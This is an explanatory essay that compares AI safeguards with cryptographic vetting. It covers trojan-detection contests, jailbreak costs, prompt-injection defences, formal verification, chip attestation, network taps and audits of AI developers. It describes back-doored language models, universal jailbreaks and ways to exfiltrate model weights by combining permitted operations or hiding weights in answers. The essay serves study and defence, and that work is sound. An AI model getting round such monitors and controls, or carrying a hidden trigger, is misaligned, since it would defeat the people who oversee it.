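Detectors that scored well in one test did not always score well in another. In a 2024 round on language models, where every back door worked more than 95 per cent of the time, the four best teams' detectors separated clean models from altered ones perfectly. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on a dozen models with less reliable back doors, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, a similar change had barely affected the scores. Detectors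 often fit the details of one round too closely, and adapting a method from images to language took substantial work.

Clean models caused false alarms because they can learn accidental triggers. For instance, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a trojan with certainty. They call large language models a "security crisis" because the possible triggers are too numerous and subtle for existing methods.

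TrojAI copied some of the best features of the cipher contests, including public data and hidden tests, but it did not produce a component for everyone to adopt. AES entrants submitted fixed designs for anyone to attack, whereas TrojAI's teams submitted detectors and the organisers supplied most of the attacks, which were usually simple. TrojAI's final report lists adaptive triggers and models with more than seven billion parameters as future work. Outside researchers also participated less than IARPA had hoped.

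### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders of learned safeguards can reply that none of this matters if attacks require more resources than attackers have. Vassilev sets this goal and proposes to reach it by constantly searching for new attacks, updating frequently and recovering quickly when a safeguard fails. Cryptography also relies on attacks requiring too many resources.

There is good evidence that work on safeguards makes models harder to jailbreak. For certain types of request, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the time experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies gives the times as ten minutes and seven hours. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between companies.

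But a determined amateur could still put in seven hours. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it, so one person's work may serve thousands of others, whereas an attacker who recovers one AES key can read only what that key protects. People who cannot break the best-defended model can turn to a less protected one. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports, from tests of 28 jailbreaks, that the most advanced models keep their abilities, so attackers may not have to accept less useful answers.

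Cipher designers can also make attacks harder with little effort and by a predictable amount, because each extra bit of key doubles the work of trying every key. Developers of safeguards have no such method. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, argue that attackers will keep winning as long as a new jailbreak takes far less effort than a new defence. The reply is therefore persuasive about casual misuse, where a delay of several hours will deter many people, but much less persuasive about a terrorist group or a hostile state.

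Developers can also limit the damage from models that can send email or move money by using ordinary software to enforce fixed rules about which actions are allowed. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, on a small open-weight model. It cut the success rate of prompt injections from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack designed with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. They tried only one kind of adaptive attack on one weak model, so the result is preliminary. Such rules cannot stop a model from writing something dangerous, but they are short enough for people to read, and they stay the same when the developer retrains the model.

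## Formal proofs for AI systems and for the software around them

Engineers can prove properties of ordinary software that nobody can yet prove of a learned safeguard. Some researchers hope to show that an AI system is safe using formal verification, the method used to prove some cryptographic code in Firefox and Chrome correct. Others want to prove only that the software around a model works correctly, including the code that runs the model and keeps users' data separate.

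### Proving that an AI system is safe

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed requiring a proof for anything dangerous that an AI system might do. The proposal builds on "proof-carrying code", which George Necula published in 1998. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to hardware, so that AI chips would not run unproved code and DNA synthesis machines would not make a sequence without a proof that it was safe. The AI system's intelligence or motives would not matter, because no system can prove a false statement. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, and one widely used checker has only 300 lines of code.

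They did not expect to prove much about neural networks, whose inner workings they considered too messy. They proposed using neural networks to discover useful methods, then having AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code with proofs. People would still decide the specifications, with help from AI.

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a more general framework, "guaranteed safe AI", which checks an AI system's proposed actions before they take effect. It has three parts, which an electricity grid can illustrate:

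1. The world model predicts what an action could do, such as how the current in each power line would change if a generator slowed down.
2. The safety specification defines what must not happen. For example, no line may carry more than 1,000 amps.
3. The verifier approves an action only if it can prove that, according to the world model, the action will not break the specification, or that the chance of this is below a fixed limit.

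The world model does not have to be exact. If it predicts a current between 700 and 900 amps, the verifier can approve the action without knowing the true figure. If it predicts between 700 and 1,050 amps, the verifier must refuse, although the action would probably have been harmless. A vague model therefore makes the system less useful but not less safe, as long as the true value always falls within the predicted range.

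*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, describes how a simple backup controller could make the proofs easier. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still return the grid to safety after the AI system's next couple of steps. If it can't show this, the backup takes over.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds related work through its Safeguarded AI programme. Under the revised plan, the *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, ARIA aims to use AI to expand mathematical modelling and formal verification far beyond what is possible today. The targets include secure software and hardware as well as AI control of safety-critical systems, so the programme covers proofs for AI systems and for the software around them.

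### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework leaves the hardest part undone, which is showing that the world model matches the world. In his view, the framework's supporters have "just moved it around a bit". He would rather spend the time examining particular threats directly.

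Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection in an essay that the defence quotes at length. He points out that engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but their guarantee covered only programming errors, not the landing itself or even a faulty transistor in the lander's computer.

The two sides disagree most clearly about DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body, molecule by molecule. Hatfield-Dodds says a proof of safety for humans would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The defence replies that it would be enough to answer a narrower question, whether the virus can enter a human cell. A computer could compare each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. This test would also reject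 some useful gene therapies. The defence concedes that the wider system it has in mind is beyond current abilities.

The narrower question is more realistic than the one Tegmark and Omohundro asked, but it leaves out some harms. For example, a DNA sequence can also encode a toxin, which can poison people without infecting them. Each simplification makes a proof easier to find, but the proof then covers fewer kinds of harm.

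Defenders also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down for others to inspect. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and switch to the backup if they differ. This is a good answer for a power grid, where engineers understand the physics and small errors often show up before large ones, but a poor one where the first error could be a catastrophe.

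According to the defence, the framework suits power grids, supply chains and similar problems, but is unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. The framework therefore offers little help with the jailbreaks that companies currently try to stop with classifiers.

### What verification tools can prove about a neural network

Other researchers try to prove properties of the network itself. They usually try to prove local robustness, which means that sufficiently small changes to a particular input will not change the network's output.

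A verification tool can test this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y and outputs zero if the result is negative. If x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and y anything from 0.1 to 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool calculates such ranges for every layer. If the score for the correct label is always above the others, the tool has proved the property for every allowed change at once.

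The ranges become too wide in large networks. If two neurons both output x, and x lies in a range 0.2 wide, their difference is always zero, but simple range arithmetic puts it between −0.2 and 0.2. The tool can narrow the ranges by splitting each uncertain neuron into two cases, one where it outputs zero and one where it does not. With n such neurons there can be 2^n combinations, so 100 neurons could produce about 10^30.

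The Delegation Risk Framework's online reference guide *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* lists successful verification of small and medium networks that classify tiny images. In one result on handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the verified error was 6.68 per cent, meaning the tool could not guarantee a correct answer for about one digit in fifteen. Hatfield-Dodds calls even a language model with a few billion parameters far too large for verification tools. He adds that many proofs treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, so a rounding error could invalidate the conclusion.

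Even if faster tools could analyse the largest models, researchers would still need a property to prove. They can define a limit on how much an attacker changes each pixel in an image, but they have no comparable measure for rewording a harmful request.

### A specification that can be written and one that cannot

Suppose that a company runs a model for two customers, A and B, on the same server. An isolation layer, a piece of ordinary software, has to stop B from learning anything about A's data. If a and a′ are any two sets of data that A might have, and b is anything B might do, the specification is

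view_B(a, b) = view_B(a′, b).

This means that B sees the same thing whatever data A has. The formula describes no particular attack, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* presents this as a main advantage of the method, but warns that the protection depends on what people manage to write down.

A simple layer might divide a server's memory into pages and record which customer owns each one. Customers can read and write their own pages, release them, and claim free ones. To prove that customer B cannot learn customer A's data, the proof compares two copies of the server that differ only in that data, and must show that every operation gives B the same answer on both. Reading and writing pass this test, but claiming fails because B can claim a page that A has released and read whatever A left there.

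Erasing released pages closes that leak, but the proof still fails because the layer may refuse B's claim when memory runs low, and B can infer from the refusal how much memory A is using. Giving each customer a fixed set of pages leaves some memory idle but closes both leaks, and the proof then succeeds. A programmer who tested the original layer might easily have missed the second leak.

Someone still has to define B's "view". If it covers only the answers the layer returns, the proof does not rule out timing leaks like those that exposed AES keys.

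"Causes no harm" can be put into a similar form. For every prompt p, the specification would be

harm(the world after the model answers p) = 0.

Nobody can define harm as a mathematical function or calculate the state of the world after an answer. The same explanation of how to open a lock helps both a tenant who has lost a key and a burglar, so a definition of harm would have to cover the reader and what the reader does next. A company could instead prove that no answer contains a phrase from a fixed list. That specification is exact, but attackers could get around it by asking for different words.

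### Securing the machines that run a model

Isolation is one of several properties of the surrounding software that engineers can specify. Another, suggested by Tegmark and Omohundro, is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, proposes sites designed around such properties, which would run trained models while protecting them from the most capable foreign governments. Designers would divide each site into strictly separated parts, use one-way links between some of them, and formally verify the protocols the parts use to communicate. RAND says that such sites could be built now with proven technology, but recommends them mainly for national security and emergency services because they would have fixed software and few outside connections.

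Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft SL5 standard for protecting advanced models as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures that many organisations already follow. The draft also requires encryption devices with FIPS 140-3 certificates, so AI companies can rely on laboratory tests that others have already paid for. Those tests remain useful because an encryption device does the same job whether it carries model weights or bank records. The certificate provides no evidence about the model or about the software at either end of the link.

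### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, cost was the main reason so few programs had proofs. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs apart. They wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports a ratio of 8 to 1 for CompCert, a verified compiler.

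Formal verification could produce very secure software. Defense One (2025) describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for verified flight software for a small drone and then invited expert teams to hack it, but none succeeded. The article calls the software "unbreakable", which overstates the result because a proof rules out only the failures that its specification covers.

AI has since made proofs much cheaper to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company Theorem worked with Anthropic on the project. The proofs are 900 times as long as those for seL4, but the two projects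 proved different things, so length is a poor measure of how much each achieved. The new proofs apply to compiled code, so a compiler error could not invalidate them.

Nobody needs to read 180 million lines of proof, since people have to trust only the proof checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it does not matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

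They also have to trust the specification, which the checker cannot validate. Suppose an AI model has to write a sorting program, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the checker will accept the proof. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. If AI writes the specification as well as the proof, someone still has to notice such omissions.

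Mathematics avoids most of this difficulty. In 2026 Anthropic's AI agents wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2, and mathematicians had agreed on that statement for centuries. Most software has no agreed statement of what to prove, a problem that Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois discussed in a 2025 essay titled *Specifications Don't Exist*.

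Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs but that modelling and specification would remain the harder part. The 2026 results support his prediction about proofs and do not refute the rest. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI hope that AI will also help people write specifications, for instance by finding surprising cases that a draft permits. Such a search would have exposed the empty list, but it is less likely to settle what counts as harm.

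Cryptographic software is a better test of formal verification than most software because its protocols already have exact descriptions. Galois' *High Voltage* outlines a RAND-funded attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program in the Linux kernel that creates encrypted links between computers. At seL4's rate of 435 lines per person-year, the work would take nearly three person-years, but the project aims to finish in days or weeks. Two teams are using different proof tools, and if they fail, they plan to document what stopped them.

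Even a complete proof would leave WireGuard dependent on Curve25519, one of the elliptic curves in doubt since December 2026.

### Whether proofs about parts combine

Proofs about separate parts combine if each proof establishes what the next one assumes. The proof for the isolation layer assumes that the processor follows the layer's record of who owns each page. A proof about the processor's design could establish this, although someone would still have to check that the chip in the server matches the design.

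Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which an attacker leaks data by combining operations that are each permitted. Suppose one operation copies model weights into temporary storage, and another sends the contents of temporary storage to an outside log. Each would pass a check on its own, because the first sends nothing outside and the second doesn't access the weights directly, but running one after the other leaks the model. They say that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this, and suggest restricting the chips to operations that engineers have verified in combination as well as separately.

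A better specification can allow proofs about individual operations to be combined. It could require every operation to mark its output as secret if any of its inputs was secret, and to block marked data from leaving the system. If each operation follows this rule, so does any sequence of them. But a model's answers depend on its secret weights, so the rule needs an exception for answers, and an attacker could try to hide weights in those answers.

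SL5 therefore also requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave the most protected area. For example, a link limited to one megabit per second carries at most 10.8 gigabytes a day, so a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days to steal. Engineers can calculate this limit without proving anything about the model.

Guarantees about probability combine less well. If a verifier proves that each action of an AI system has at most a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident, the limits for 100 actions add up to 100 per cent. The combined guarantee is then worthless without more information about how the risks are related. To keep the total at or below 1 per cent over 1,000 actions, the limit for each action must be 0.001 per cent.

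### The eight conditions

The eight conditions for shared vetting separate the two proposals fairly clearly, though the entries in this table are again judgements.

| Condition | Proof that an AI system is safe | Proof about the surrounding software |
|---|---|---|
| Exact definition | Only in well-understood fields | Yes, for properties such as isolation |
| Small and fixed | No; the world changes | Part; small components can stay fixed |
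| Carries over | Part; AI systems doing the same job can share a world model | Part; only where the proof's assumptions hold |
| Checkable breaks | Part; an error in the world model may be hard to demonstrate | Yes |
| Full publication | Part; possible, but rarely tested | Part; companies keep much of their code private |
| Rewards for attackers | Little so far | Part |
| Power to compel | No | Part; buyers can require it |
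| Replacement at hand | Part; a backup controller | Part |

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts that developers will save money by reusing world models and specifications for successive AI systems. This reuse is the closest the Guaranteed Safe AI framework comes to a shared standard. A specification for power lines could probably serve many grids, but each grid would need its own world model, which its operator would have to update whenever the equipment changed.

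When proofs are easy to produce, changes to the software around an AI system are less of a problem. If developers alter a verified program, AI can try to repair the proof. If it succeeds, outsiders don't need years of failed attacks to gain confidence in the new version, as they did with AES. They still have to examine the specification, which should change much less often than the code.

The proof checker meets the technical conditions best. It is small, it does the same job for every user, and a break is exactly defined. Anyone who gets a checker to accept a proof that 0 = 1 has broken it, and others can confirm the break by running the checker on the same file. Experts could examine a few checkers as thoroughly as they examined AES, and every developer who published a proof would benefit.

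## Hardware attestation and outside audits of AI developers

A company can publish a correct proof about its software and then run different software. People who use a model over the internet see only its answers, so they must trust the company about which model produced them. Two proposals would give them outside assurance, as certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers do for websites. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. In an audit, outside experts examine the company.

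### How a chip vouches for software

Attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the operating system cannot read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how someone elsewhere can check what was started there. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. At the factory, the chip maker gives each chip its own private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
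2. When the protected program starts, the hardware hashes its code and settings. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
3. A verifier sends the machine a random number. The chip signs the number together with the measurement and returns both as an attestation report.
4. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's root key, that the random number is the right one, and that the measurement matches a list of approved software.

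The random number prevents the machine's owner from replaying an old report. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) outlines the IETF's standard description of such exchanges, which separates the verifier from the "relying party", who acts on the verifier's result. A hospital could therefore use an attested AI service without employing anyone who can read the reports.

The attestation report covers a model only if the system also measures the model's weights, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that not every deployment does so. If the system does measure them, an auditor can record the hash of the model they tested, and a customer can later confirm that the service loaded the same model, because changing a single weight would change the hash.

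A hash identifies a model but doesn't describe it. A model with a hidden back door, or one that readily explains how to make a weapon, would still produce a valid report. The measurement also covers the software only at launch, so it may not reveal that someone exploited a bug afterwards. A report from one machine gives no information about others, so a company could attest its public service honestly while training a dangerous model in another building.

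Verifiers also have to trust the chip maker to protect its root key, much as browsers trust a CA. The machine's owner is a greater worry, because an AI developer that wants to deceive a verifier can open its own machines in private, whereas DigiNotar's intruder had to break in over a network. Researchers with physical access have already defeated current trusted hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, therefore calls for enclosures that prevent such attacks or at least record them.

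### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Chip makers keep the designs of their AI chips secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding hardware, called flexHEG, that anyone could inspect. ARIA, the British agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, commissioned the study.

A flexHEG device has two main parts. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, so it can read all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip. A secure enclosure surrounds both the processor and the chip. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the private key that signs the device's statements, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

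If a treaty limited how much computation anyone could use to train a model, each guarantee processor could count its own chip's operations. The processors could then add up their counts over encrypted links and sign a statement that the total was below the limit, without revealing the total. With different firmware (the built-in software that controls a device), they could stop the training when it reached the limit.

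Checking a chip's past work and making promises about its future work require different enclosures. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that one that merely shows signs of tampering is enough for checking past work, because it would expose secret cheating. A promise about future work must also hold against an owner willing to break it openly, so the enclosure must disable the chip before the owner can get around the rules.

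The guarantee processor might have to install new firmware about every three months or else block the chip. Petrie and colleagues would let the parties decide who approves changes to the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. This choice matters as much as the engineering, because if every update needed the group's approval, members could shut down a rival's data centres within about three months by withholding it.

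The design would be open source so that outsiders could look for back doors, as they did with AES. But a chip, unlike a cipher, has to be manufactured, and a buyer cannot easily confirm that the finished chip matches the published design. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Petrie and colleagues propose that all the parties monitor the supply chain instead.

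Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but their own estimates make this unrealistic for hardware built into AI chips. They allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in advanced AI development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a chip maker starts work. Adding parts to existing machines would be faster, such as by replacing each server's network card with one that contains a guarantee processor, but an attacker could disconnect such parts more easily. Changing firmware or software would be faster still but would depend on the limited security of existing devices.

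### Checking without a chip that both sides trust

A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, avoids the need for a chip that rival governments both trust. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The system, which Cankaya presents as a working draft for experts to criticise, would work like this:

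1. Devices called network taps copy all the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. They hash it in small batches and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The data centre's owner keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly. The owner also recomputes the hashes to confirm that the taps have sent nothing else.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner must supply the matching data to a sealed room inside the data centre.
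4. At least three separate computer systems in the room check the data against the hashes and rerun the AI model to see whether it gives the recorded answers. The owner trusts one system, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third.
5. If the systems agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The hashes act as commitments because the owner cannot feasibly find innocent data with the same hashes to substitute later. Both sides need to inspect a few optical parts, such as the splitters that copy light from one fibre into two, but these contain no computer chips and are much easier to examine.

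Random checks work well against large violations. If one workload in 1,000 breaks the rules and the verifier checks 3,000, the chance of missing every violation is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. A government that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid detection every time, while the inspector needs to catch it only once, just as a persistent attacker needs to get past a chatbot's filter only once. But the checks would probably miss a single forbidden request among a million.

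A mismatch can occur without cheating, because AI chips can give slightly different results if they add the same numbers in a different order, and stray radiation can flip a bit. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate such cases, since a treaty could collapse if governments treated every fault as a violation. The taps also miss undeclared data centres, so inspectors would still need satellite images and intelligence to find them.

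The taps themselves should be cheap. A separate study, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the cost of monitoring a data centre's links to the outside world at less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Tapping the much faster links between the servers is harder.

### How ready the parts are

Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expected new features inside AI chips to take several years, while separate monitoring devices might take only a few months of focused work. They expected verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years.

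Assessments from 2026 suggest that a few months was optimistic. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot with network taps and recomputation on one rack of AI servers, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo also grades progress across the field, and several of its grades are "not on track", according to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*.

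Nvidia's H100 chip already offers attestation, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that attestation on AI chips still needs research before regulators could rely on it. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Google and Amazon both offer protected computing with attestation, but not yet through Vertex AI and Bedrock, the main services through which their customers use AI models.

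| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attestation on ordinary processors | On sale |
| Attestation on AI chips | On sale, but typically unsuitable for the largest models |
| FlexHEG built into AI chips | Proposed |
| Network taps | Pilot under way; checks on correct installation not on track |
| Recomputation | Prototypes; server security not on track, adversarial testing not started |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a model gave an answer without revealing the model | Still too slow for the most advanced models |
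| Neutral data centre, which rival states would build and guard together | Still needs a realistic plan |

Lucid hopes to speed up the adversarial testing. It is adding several kinds of monitoring to two servers, which hold 16 AI chips in total, and a government-funded institute will try to defeat them. The institute writes its own test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad. This is much closer than a private evaluation to how cryptographers examined AES. Lucid acknowledges that nobody knows how to extend such a system to 100,000 chips.

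### Auditing the company

Hardware attestation can show which model a company is running, but not whether its managers ignored a warning about that model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine the most advanced developers as whole organisations, including the models they use only internally. The auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

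Audits differ in how far they rely on what the company tells the auditors, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess particular systems.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon.
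- **AAL-3** would take still less on trust, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any serious deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

Auditors would get much deeper access than most outside testers have now. Depending on the level of audit, they might examine a model's internals, how the company trained it and how the company allocates computing power. They might also read records of safety decisions and interview staff. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its premises, or have an AI system summarise it.

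An audit's scope matters, as gaps in the audits of Symantec's partners showed, and so does the auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and AI development. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they examine. Until someone finds one, AI audits will share this basic weakness with CA audits.

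Developers have begun to accept outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had endorsed compulsory outside reviews. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI companies agreed in December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The agreement's effectiveness will depend on what the auditors may see and who can dismiss them.

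### Standards for the auditors to use

Auditors can check a certificate authority against detailed rules, such as the deadline for revoking a faulty certificate. AI auditors have far fewer such rules. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It describes how an organisation should manage risks but does not set a level of safety that a model must reach.

In Europe, standards have legal weight because companies can use them to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them, but the work has been slow. In October 2025, they announced an exceptional shortcut (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If a draft does well in public consultation, they can publish it without a final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. This shortcut would be reckless for a cipher that manufacturers were about to build into hardware,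 but companies can revise a management procedure fairly easily.

EN 18286, the first of the standards due for publication, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to develop and check its AI systems. Digital Policy Alert gives its adoption date as 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as 14 October. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the European Commission must also "harmonise" each standard before companies can use it to demonstrate compliance. Other standards were still in public consultation that summer. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* reports that in May EU legislators provisionally agreed to delay the rules for high-risk AI until 2027 and 2028, partly to allow time for the standards.

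A quality-management standard is more like the rules for certificate authorities than like AES. An auditor can check whether a company follows its procedures, but two companies could follow their own equally well and produce models that differ greatly in how easily people can misuse them.

### Compared with the web's system

| | Web certificates | Hardware attestation | AI audits |
|---|---|---|---|
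| Who vouches | Certificate authority | Chip maker | Auditor |
| Who could remove trust | Browser makers | Verifiers, by rejecting a chip maker's key | An accreditation body, for auditors; governments, buyers and insurers, for developers |
| Public log | Certificate Transparency | None in general use; could list model hashes | None in general use; could list audit findings |
| When it goes out of date | After 200 days at most, falling to 47 | When the software changes | Within days or weeks, in some respects |

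Browser makers could remove DigiNotar because websites had dozens of other CAs to choose from. A verifier could reject reports signed under Nvidia's root key just as easily, but most developers could not quickly replace their Nvidia chips. A threat to remove a chip maker would therefore put little pressure on it, even if it had protected its keys badly.

An auditor would be easier to remove. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. But nobody has the kind of power over AI developers that browser makers have over certificate authorities. Governments could require audits as a condition of contracts, and insurers could require them as a condition of cover, but each would reach only some of a developer's business.

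A public log could prevent a developer from having one model audited and serving another. The developer would enter the hash of every model version in an append-only log, and auditors would attach their findings to the hashes. A customer's software could then refuse to send data to any machine whose attestation report did not match an entry. Harack and colleagues list a model registry and "model fingerprint attestation" among the possible tools. Like a public log of certificates, the log would show that a model existed, but someone would still have to judge whether the model was safe.

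Such a log would also help with audits that go out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. If a finding depends on the model staying the same, attestation can check that every time someone connects. A finding about a company's safety culture can become false without any change to the software, so people need to check it again.

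### What an open competition could choose

Competitions like those for AES and SHA-3 work for a fixed design that anyone can attack. The network tap is the best candidate for a competition among these proposals. Cankaya wants its circuits to be minimal and impossible to reprogram, with the one exactly defined job of hashing the passing traffic and sending out only the hashes. Anyone who made a tap miss a message or leak a secret could demonstrate the failure to others. The formats for attestation reports and log entries would suit a competition for similar reasons.

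The guarantee processor is a harder case because its firmware would keep changing, though teams could still compete over the hardware and the update mechanism. IFP, an American think tank, suggests a publicly funded programme in which several teams could pursue rival designs in the open. It estimates that a mature prototype would take three years and about $30 million. The teams could attack one another's enclosures, but this requires laboratory equipment and devices to destroy, so far fewer people could take part than in the attacks on AES. Each manufacturer's version of the winning design would then need its own testing, as cryptographic modules do under FIPS 140.

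A competition could not settle which rules the guarantee processors should enforce, because that is a political choice. It also could not permanently settle which auditor to trust or who should operate a neutral data centre, because organisations change after they are chosen.
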